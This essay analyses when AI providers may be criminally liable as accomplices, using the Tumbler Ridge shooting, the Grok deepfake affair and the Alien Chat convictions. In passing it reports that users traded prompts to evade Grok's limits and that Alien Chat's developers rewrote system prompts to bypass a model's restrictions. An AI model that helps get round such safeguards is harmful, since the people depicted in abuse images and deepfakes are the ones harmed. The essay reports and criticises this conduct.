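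*Rice* would be a good precedent against a company that trained a chatbot to coach contract killers. It is much less useful against the maker of a general-purpose model, which has made no such concession and whose product has many lawful uses. The court's warning even gives that maker an argument that knowledge is not enough. Whether a model's answers are protected speech at all is still in dispute. In October 2026, in another civil case, the widow of a Florida State shooting victim told a federal court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

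### What the provider knows

Suppose a hosted model has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them ask for help with a crime they mean to commit. An automatic filter flags 900 of them, but it also wrongly flags 10,000 other users, such as novelists, criminology students and people making jokes. About 8 per cent of the 10,900 flagged users mean to commit a crime.

| What the provider has to go on | Chance that a given account is genuine |
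|---|---|
| Nothing but the total number of users | 1 in 100,000 |
| The filter did not flag the account | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The filter flagged the account | About 1 in 12 |
| An employee has read the chat | Depends on the chat, and can be close to certain |

Before the filter runs, the provider has only general knowledge of misuse: it is practically certain that some users will commit crimes but has no reason to suspect any particular one. The Supreme Court refused in *Smith & Wesson* to make merchants accomplices on that basis. A prosecutor could argue that practical certainty is how the *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge of a result, and that a man who throws a grenade into a crowd knows he will kill without knowing whom. But that argument applies equally to carmakers, banks and telephone companies, which can all be sure that some customers will use their products for crime.

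A flag raises the probability that a user is planning a crime more than 8,000-fold, but only to about 8 per cent. The provider can be sure that roughly 900 of the 10,900 flagged users are planning crimes, but it cannot tell which ones. Someone who leaves all the accounts open without investigating may be reckless, but does not have particular knowledge of any crime, and 8 per cent is far below the high probability that willful blindness requires.

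An employee who opens a flagged chat may learn that an identified user is planning a specific crime. Suppose the user writes that he will shoot his brother-in-law on Friday and asks how to get past the building's alarm. The employee can't be certain that he will go through with it, but few accomplices could be certain of that. If she decides to leave the account open, any further answer the model gives him is help that the company gives knowingly. If she reads on and finds that the brother-in-law is a character in a screenplay, the company knows less about a crime than the flag had suggested.

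A provider could become willfully blind after the filter flags a chat but before anyone reads it. Suppose the filter also scores each account, and tests show that 450 of the 500 highest-scoring accounts belong to users who are planning crimes. A manager who knows this and forbids anyone to open those chats believes that each user is very probably planning a crime, and has taken a deliberate step to avoid finding out. She could hardly argue that reading them would take too long, since at five minutes a chat it would take about 42 hours. A manager who leaves all 10,900 flagged chats unread has a much better excuse, because most of them are innocent and reading them would take about 900 hours.

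### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things through its people, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. On that view, a model's processing of a murder plan gives the company no more knowledge than a bank gets from security footage nobody watches. This would answer a prosecutor who might argue that the company knew what was in every chat because its model had processed them all, including the ones no employee opened.

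The doctrine of collective knowledge does not easily show that a provider knew what was in a chat no employee read. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, so that a bank could not escape liability by dividing its work into small pieces. But each fact the jury could add was known to some employee, and no employee knows the contents of an unread chat.

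Under this rule, a company could reduce what it "knows" by replacing its human reviewers with software. If managers made the change to avoid learning of crimes, a court could apply the doctrine of willful blindness. A company that made the change because software is faster and usually more accurate would be harder to convict. A legislature could treat an automated warning as notice to the company, but it would then have to decide how reliable the warning must be. If it accepted warnings that were correct only 8 per cent of the time, it would be treating the company as knowing of 10,000 crimes that nobody was planning.

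If the same 100 million people had downloaded an open-weight model, its creator's last act of help would be the release. The creator would therefore stay in the first row of the table unless it already had particular knowledge that day, for example because a known gang had told it what they were waiting to do with the model. If the creator later publishes an improved version or helps a user adapt the model, that is a new act, and anything it has learned in the meantime is relevant.

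### Silence and closed accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence. The company banned her, but she opened a second account that it did not detect. Michigan Public, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that staff were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, but that the company decided against it. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself.

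British Columbia filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*. The province also says that OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). It is therefore unclear how specific the conversations were. This matters a great deal because OpenAI could have known of the user's interest in gun violence without knowing of a plan to attack a school. Faculty, students and victims' families had already brought 37 civil suits in California (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from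 witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026).

A criminal charge of aiding the murders would be hard to prove because of the timing. Before the flag, the model was answering Van Rootselaar, but staff had not seen what she was writing. After they saw it, the company stopped answering her. Any help from the second account came when, according to OpenAI, nobody there knew the account was hers. The case would be much stronger if records showed that an employee had connected the two accounts and left the second one open.

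Closing an account withdraws help, so it cannot be aiding, even if it was a poor substitute for calling the police. Keeping silent is an omission, and Canada's Criminal Code covers anyone who omits to do something "for the purpose of aiding" an offender. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Hibbert* (1995) that purpose here means intention, so the accomplice need not want the crime to succeed. Even so, company leaders who kept quiet to protect users' privacy or avoid embarrassment did not do so in order to help a killer. In the United States, silence would normally count as aiding only if a law had required the company to speak.

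Section 138 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder, or of certain other serious crimes, while it can still be prevented and fails to report it in time. An employee who read an unmistakable murder plan and told nobody could be guilty as the principal in this offence, not as an accomplice to the murder. This offence fits the complaint about Tumbler Ridge much better than aiding does. It also fits Uthmeier's complaint that Ikner's questions should have led OpenAI to alert the police, although section 138 would not apply if no person at the company had seen the questions.

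### Whether knowledge should be enough

If staff had read an unmistakable plan for a shooting, and managers had left the account open because the user paid his bills, the only question left would be whether knowledge is enough to make the provider an accomplice. In *United States v. Fountain* (1985), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit thought the answer should depend on the crime. He compared a shopkeeper who sells a dress to a woman he knows to be a prostitute with a gun dealer whose customer says he wants to kill his mother-in-law. Posner would treat only the dealer as an accomplice, because the law has much more reason to deter help with murder. A California court took a similar view in *People v. Lauria* (1967), which concerned a telephone answering service that knowingly took calls for prostitutes. The court rejected a conspiracy charge, but suggested that knowledge alone might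 be enough to infer intent if the customer's crime were a serious felony.

These decisions would help a prosecutor in a murder case, but they do not override the statutes and jury instructions that require purpose. Critics object that the purpose standard acquits thoroughly blameworthy people. The managers in this example knew that people were likely to die and valued a subscription more than those people's lives. Their indifference to whether the gunman attacked seems a poor reason to acquit them. Jurors may infer purpose from such facts, but the outcome then depends on how broadly they are willing to define "purpose".

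Defenders of the purpose standard reply that every general-purpose provider knows some of its users are criminals, so a knowledge standard would make every provider an accomplice. This objection defeats a standard based on general knowledge, which would make the imaginary company guilty from its first day in business. But it doesn't apply if the standard requires particular knowledge, because the company would then be at risk only for users whose plans it had discovered.

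Their argument about monitoring is harder to answer. Under a particular-knowledge standard, a company that reads its flagged chats learns of up to 900 planned crimes and could be prosecuted over each one if it responds badly, while a competitor that never built a filter learns of none. The usual reply is that the monitoring company can protect itself by closing the accounts, because knowing about a crime without giving further help is not aiding it. That works for the man with the brother-in-law, but less well for ambiguous chats, which may look like obvious plans to a jury that knows someone died. A cautious company might close all 10,900 accounts, cutting off about eleven innocent users for every one planning a crime, or it might decide that monitoring is too risky.

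Some rules fall between the two standards. A 1953 draft of the *Model Penal Code* would have covered anyone who knowingly gave a criminal substantial help, but the American Law Institute chose purpose instead. New York has a lesser offence of criminal facilitation, which covers a person who believes he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and whose help that person then uses to commit a felony. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applies a special rule to ordinary business services. A supplier is an accomplice if he knows that the customer's conduct is aimed solely at committing a crime, but usually not if he merely thinks this possible, unless the risk is so high that he has in effect made the criminal's cause his own.

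In the imaginary company, the German rule would cover the managers who read the plan and carried on, but normally not those who had seen only an 8 per cent flag. New York's offence would cover the same managers but would not make them murderers, which seems fairer given what they did. Neither rule gives a company any reason to look for crimes. A legislature could create one only by requiring monitoring, or by promising not to prosecute companies that look for crimes and act promptly on what they find.

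## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

Making a realistic image of child sexual abuse is usually a crime in itself, as is keeping or sharing one, whereas a fake bank letter becomes part of a crime only when somebody uses it to deceive. When a hosted model produces an abuse image, the provider's own computers have made it, and they may also have stored it or shown it to other people. A prosecutor can then try to charge the provider as a principal, for its own acts.

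Charging the company as a principal, for committing the crime itself, avoids the dispute about whether a helper must want the crime to succeed. 18 U.S.C. section 2252A makes it a federal offence to knowingly distribute, receive or possess child pornography (the statute's term for CSAM), which includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from real ones. A company whose managers learn that such an image is on its servers and leave it there knowingly possesses it, whatever they think of the user who asked for it. But somebody at the company must still know about the image, which is hard to prove when no employee has read the chat.

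The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an adult, but not to make one. A user who keeps the picture to himself commits no crime under the Act, so the provider can't be his accomplice under it, although some state laws go further. If the provider's own account posts the picture on a social network, the provider may itself be the publisher. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, that its own actions violated the state's criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The letter demanded that the company stop, but it was not a criminal charge.

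A provider can also commit an offence before anyone uses its model. *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok* (Jonniaux, 2026) describes a complaint by an abuse victim who accuses xAI of training its model on images of that abuse. If that were true and someone at xAI had known it, prosecutors could charge possession without mentioning a user. Even careful companies face a legal risk, because a safety tester who asks a model for CSAM to check its filters may commit an offence if the filters fail. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with this by letting ministers authorise such tests.

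American law also requires a provider that knows of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Providers have no duty to search for it, but one that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined. Michigan Public (2026) describes a civil class action in which one plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images, and the plaintiffs allege that the company's reporting was inadequate.

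### One scenario under German law

The German study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues is the most detailed account of how these offences might apply to a provider. Two computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user in Germany asks an image model for CSAM and gets it. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed it separately, then did the same for variations that changed the model's purpose, its filters, how the provider had published it, and other properties. They resolved the differences between their first answers in joint meetings.

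In the basic scenario, the user is the principal, and the person legally responsible for the model may be an accomplice. Much depends on moderation, meaning everything the provider does to stop the model from producing such images. If state-of-the-art moderation has reduced the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, the four lawyers think aiding is unlikely. If moderation is missing or out of date, a court may infer that the provider consciously accepted the risk, which is enough for conditional intent.

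Moderation has to be up to date when the user gets access to the model. For a hosted model, that means at every request, because the provider can update the filters between requests. For an open-weight model, it means on the day of the download, not the day of publication. A researcher who published a model with excellent filters in 2024 could therefore be at risk if someone downloads it in 2027. That seems fair if the researcher can still take the file down and chooses not to. It is much harder to justify if the file is in a permanent archive, because the researcher can no longer remove it. The study advises against using archives that do not allow removal.

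If someone else modifies the model before the user gets it, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further from the crime. The original developer can still be liable if their own contribution made the misuse possible. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosting a model rather than releasing it for download, because a host can still act on any abuse it discovers, although the discovery may also oblige it to act. Moving the servers abroad does not prevent prosecution, since German law allows prosecution of CSAM offences committed anywhere by anyone.

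Storing and sharing the images can lead to further offences. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a provider that unknowingly stores a user's illegal images is not liable if it removes them promptly once it learns of them. But that protection covers information that users provide, and a prosecutor could object that the provider's own model made the image. If the provider knows that users are sharing CSAM through its service and lets them continue, it may be aiding distribution. If it knowingly sells chat histories that contain CSAM, it may be distributing the material as a principal.

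These conclusions are informed predictions. They cover only German law, other German lawyers might disagree, and no provider will be convicted unless a prosecutor and then a court accept the reasoning. One precedent is discouraging for both providers and prosecutors. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an internet provider, a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach CSAM through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction in 1999.

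### Whether a ban in the terms of use counts against the provider

Many providers forbid CSAM in their terms of use. The German study concludes that such a ban is no defence, and that a prosecutor can use it as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it.

Deleting the clause that warns users, as a lawyer might advise, would achieve little, because a prosecutor could easily prove without it that the company knew of the risk. Everyone who builds image models knows that some people will try to make CSAM with them, and the study suggests that technically expert providers can hardly claim otherwise. This weakens the objection that using the clause as evidence penalises caution by leaving a company that warns its users worse off than one that says nothing.

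The study goes too far in treating the clause banning these images as evidence that the provider accepted the danger. Conditional intent requires both seeing the danger and accepting it, and a ban proves only that the provider saw the danger. Someone who puts up a sign saying "Danger, thin ice" has not accepted that skaters will drown. In the Winny case, Japan's Supreme Court counted Kaneko's warnings to users in his favour. A ban should help a provider that also filters requests and closes accounts, because all three suggest that it seriously trusted the images would not appear. If the provider never enforces the ban, a court could reasonably conclude that it knew about the problem and chose to do nothing beyond stating the ban.

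### The Grok affair

xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, is the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In December 2025 it gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images, including on Musk's social network X. People quickly began asking Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that almost 30 per cent of the images of children that the group found were still on X a week or more after being flagged.

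The group extrapolated from a sample and counted people in swimwear and underwear, so its estimate is not a count of crimes, but it amounts to roughly 190 images a minute. Staff at xAI could not have looked at them all, but by early January they must have known what was happening, which gave the company general knowledge of misuse. It had particular knowledge of the images that someone had flagged and a member of staff had looked at.

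French prosecutors were already investigating X over other matters. According to POLITICO, two members of parliament contacted the prosecutors about the deepfakes on 2 January 2026, and the prosecutors added the complaint to the existing case. On 3 February they searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk for questioning, as the Associated Press' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026) reports. The Parquet de Paris (2026), the city's public prosecutor's office, said then that its approach was constructive and that it aimed to make X comply with French law. Musk did not appear for questioning in April.

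On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The list of offences that the Parquet de Paris published begins with complicity in possessing pornographic images of a minor, and in distributing, offering or making them available as an organised group. It also includes unlawfully collecting personal data, processing it without adequate security, and fraudulently extracting data. Newsday adds the dissemination of non-consensual images and the denial of crimes against humanity. French law requires knowledge, but not purpose, for complicity.

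The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Linda Yaccarino (X's former chief executive) and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). This makes someone a formal suspect but is not a finding of guilt. Musk had called the original inquiry politically motivated. In late August, deputy prosecutor Johanna Brousse was still calling for the judges to place him under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

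The same prosecutors' office moved much faster against a site devoted to deepfakes. Police arrested its operator on 10 June 2026, and two days later the Parquet de Paris announced a trial for 7 July on charges that included complicity in distributing deepfakes. The site made its money from advertising around the deepfakes, so its operator could hardly argue that they were an unwanted side effect of another business.

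In July 2026 xAI sued a user, a 67-year-old man, in Texas. It accused him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children (24matins, *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes*, 2026) and of getting round Grok's safeguards to do so (Clubic, *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice*, 2026). The suit is consistent with the company's position that it supplies a neutral tool that criminals misuse. But it is weak evidence of what anyone at xAI wanted in December 2025, because by July the company had strong reasons to distance itself from such users. The suit also suggests that xAI can reconstruct what an individual user asked for, at least when it decides to look.

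Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies on 23 November 2026. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's main allegations. The state says the companies rejected safeguards that most competitors use, marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity, and were slow to respond when users openly traded prompts for evading Grok's limits. Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Virginia also alleges that xAI merely made the abuse profitable when it restricted image generation to paying users in January.

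The company replied that such material is abhorrent, that it promptly tightened protections, and that it closes offenders' accounts and notifies the police. It also said the users responsible had deliberately broken its terms of service, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026). Both states are suing under consumer-protection laws, partly because they say the companies misled the public about the safeguards, and they can win without proving that anyone at xAI was an accomplice to a crime.

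### Purpose or indifference

If a prosecutor could prove that xAI's managers kept the safeguards weak to attract users, knowing what some of those users would do, that would establish knowledge and, in Germany, probably conditional intent. Whether it also established purpose would depend on how the crimes fitted into the managers' plan.

People act with purpose toward the means they choose as well as toward their final aim. A shopkeeper who burns down his shop for the insurance wants the fire, even if only for the money. If managers expected Grok to grow because people would use it to undress classmates and colleagues, they needed those crimes to happen, and caring only about growth would be no defence. If they expected it to grow because adults would make erotic pictures of invented people, they merely tolerated the crimes as a by-product, which is indifference rather than purpose. A jury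 could ask whether the managers would have considered the plan a failure if nobody had ever used Grok to undress a real person.

Most of Virginia's allegations are at least as consistent with indifference as with purpose. A "spicy mode" can produce legal pictures, and an instruction to assume good intent may be meant to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. The line about "teenage" and "girl" is harder to excuse in a product that generates nudity, but a reckless wish to reduce refusals could also explain it. When the Pennsylvania Attorney General called the misuse "all too predictable", he was describing a risk that xAI should have foreseen, which on its own suggests negligence.

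Restricting the tool to paying customers is stronger evidence of purpose, because by then the company had seen what users were doing with it. But the restriction could also have an innocent explanation, since fewer people would have access and payment details would make them easier to identify. Internal documents would probably settle which explanation is right. If staff had counted undressing requests as a success, or rejected a filter because it would drive away the users making them, that would be evidence of purpose much like the editing at Backpage.

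### The Alien Chat convictions

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two app developers of producing obscene material for profit because of what their chatbot wrote. Their companion app, Alien Chat, let users talk to invented characters. The developers had connected it to another company's language model and written the system prompts for the characters. The court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

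The court relied heavily on the system prompts. It found that the developers had altered them to bypass the model's built-in restrictions, so that the model would keep producing sexual content. Investigators examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29 per cent, as obscene. The sample does not show what all of the app's roughly 24,000 paying users were doing, but it makes it hard to believe that the obscene chats were rare accidents.

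The developers were convicted as principals. An accomplice charge would have been difficult because a Chinese user who has an erotic conversation in private, without selling or spreading it, generally commits no crime that the developers could have assisted. The defence argued that users had steered the conversations and that the prompts were meant to make the characters more lifelike. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned without a ruling.

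Alien Chat's altered prompts are better evidence of intent than a missing filter would be, because somebody had to notice the model's refusals, decide they were bad for the app, and write instructions to stop them. Grok's system prompt is weaker evidence of intent. The law Alien Chat's developers faced also made the sexual content itself illegal, whereas much of what Grok's "spicy mode" could make was legal. An American prosecutor would have to show that Grok's managers intended the illegal part.

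### Rules on the tool itself

Legislators can avoid much of this argument by regulating the tool instead of asking what its supplier thought about the users. The European Union has done so with a new prohibition in its AI Act that applies from 2 December 2026. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market if the system's purpose is to make CSAM or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or if it lacks reasonable safety measures against such images. Using an AI system to make these images is also prohibited.

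The EU ban is regulatory, not criminal, and authorities can impose fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They need not prove that anyone intended or knew of a particular image, although intent and negligence affect the size of the fine. A general-purpose system with reasonable safeguards falls outside the ban, so companies and regulators will argue about which safeguards are reasonable. The AI Act also distinguishes a model from a system, which has further components such as a user interface. The ban may therefore not cover the creator of an open-weight model released on its own, even though it covers a company that builds an undressing app on top of that model.

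In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSAM generator, which it defines as anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the supplier intended to help a particular user, or that any user made an image. The supplier's state of mind still matters to some extent, because it is hard to show what a program was made for without showing what its maker was trying to do. English courts also generally presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind, even if the statute does not mention one.

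The UK offence does not cover a general-purpose model with safeguards, because such a model is not made or adapted for creating CSAM. It clearly covers anyone who further trains an open-weight model on abuse images, and anyone who knowingly passes the result on. A general-purpose image tool with poor filters could breach the EU ban, but its supplier would probably not commit the UK offence unless somebody had adapted the tool for CSAM.
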